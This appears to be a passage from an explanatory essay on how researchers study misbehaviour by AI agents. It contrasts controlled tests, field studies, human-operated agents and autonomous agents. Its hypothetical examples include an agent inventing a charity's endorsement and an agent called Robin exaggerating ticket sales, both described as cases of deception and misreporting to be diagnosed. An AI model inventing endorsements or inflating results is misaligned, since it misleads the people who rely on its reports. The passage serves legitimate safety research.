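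Controlled tests can provide the rate and the comparison, but only for behaviours researchers already have in mind, and the rate applies only to the tested scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour until they adjusted their test workplaces to bring it out, so an employer can't use their rates to predict what will happen in an ordinary office. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on OpenAI's replays, argues that deliberately difficult tests remain crucial for finding rare failures, while replays of ordinary conversations are better for estimating how often a model will misbehave in use.

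Researchers can use a field study and a controlled test to answer different parts of the same question. In a controlled test, for example, they could start 50 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the memory it had just before the charity's rejection arrived. Half would receive the original email, and half a version that also said nobody had tried the website. This would show how often the model invents an endorsement from that starting point, and whether a clearer email prevents it.

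### Studying the character and the operator

Human-in-the-loop agents are better for studying operators, because an operator's judgement shows in what they keep, correct and overlook. If several choir secretaries receive the same three drafts, any difference in their choices must come from the secretaries or from chance. A skilled operator can also show the range of characters a model can produce, but not which one it would settle into without that operator.

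Fully autonomous agents are better for studying the simulated agent. They show whether Robin stays cheerful, keeps to the job and corrects its own mistakes after the secretary has left. They also reveal something about her, such as what she forgot to specify, which accounts she trusted Robin with, and how long she left it running.

If Robin exaggerates ticket sales, a researcher can give the same model a different character prompt, then give Robin's prompt to a different model. If the original model exaggerates under both prompts, the exaggeration probably comes from training. If both models exaggerate under Robin's prompt, the secretary may have caused it by asking for someone enthusiastic. If only the original model exaggerates, and only under Robin's prompt, the exaggeration comes from the interaction between the model and the prompt.
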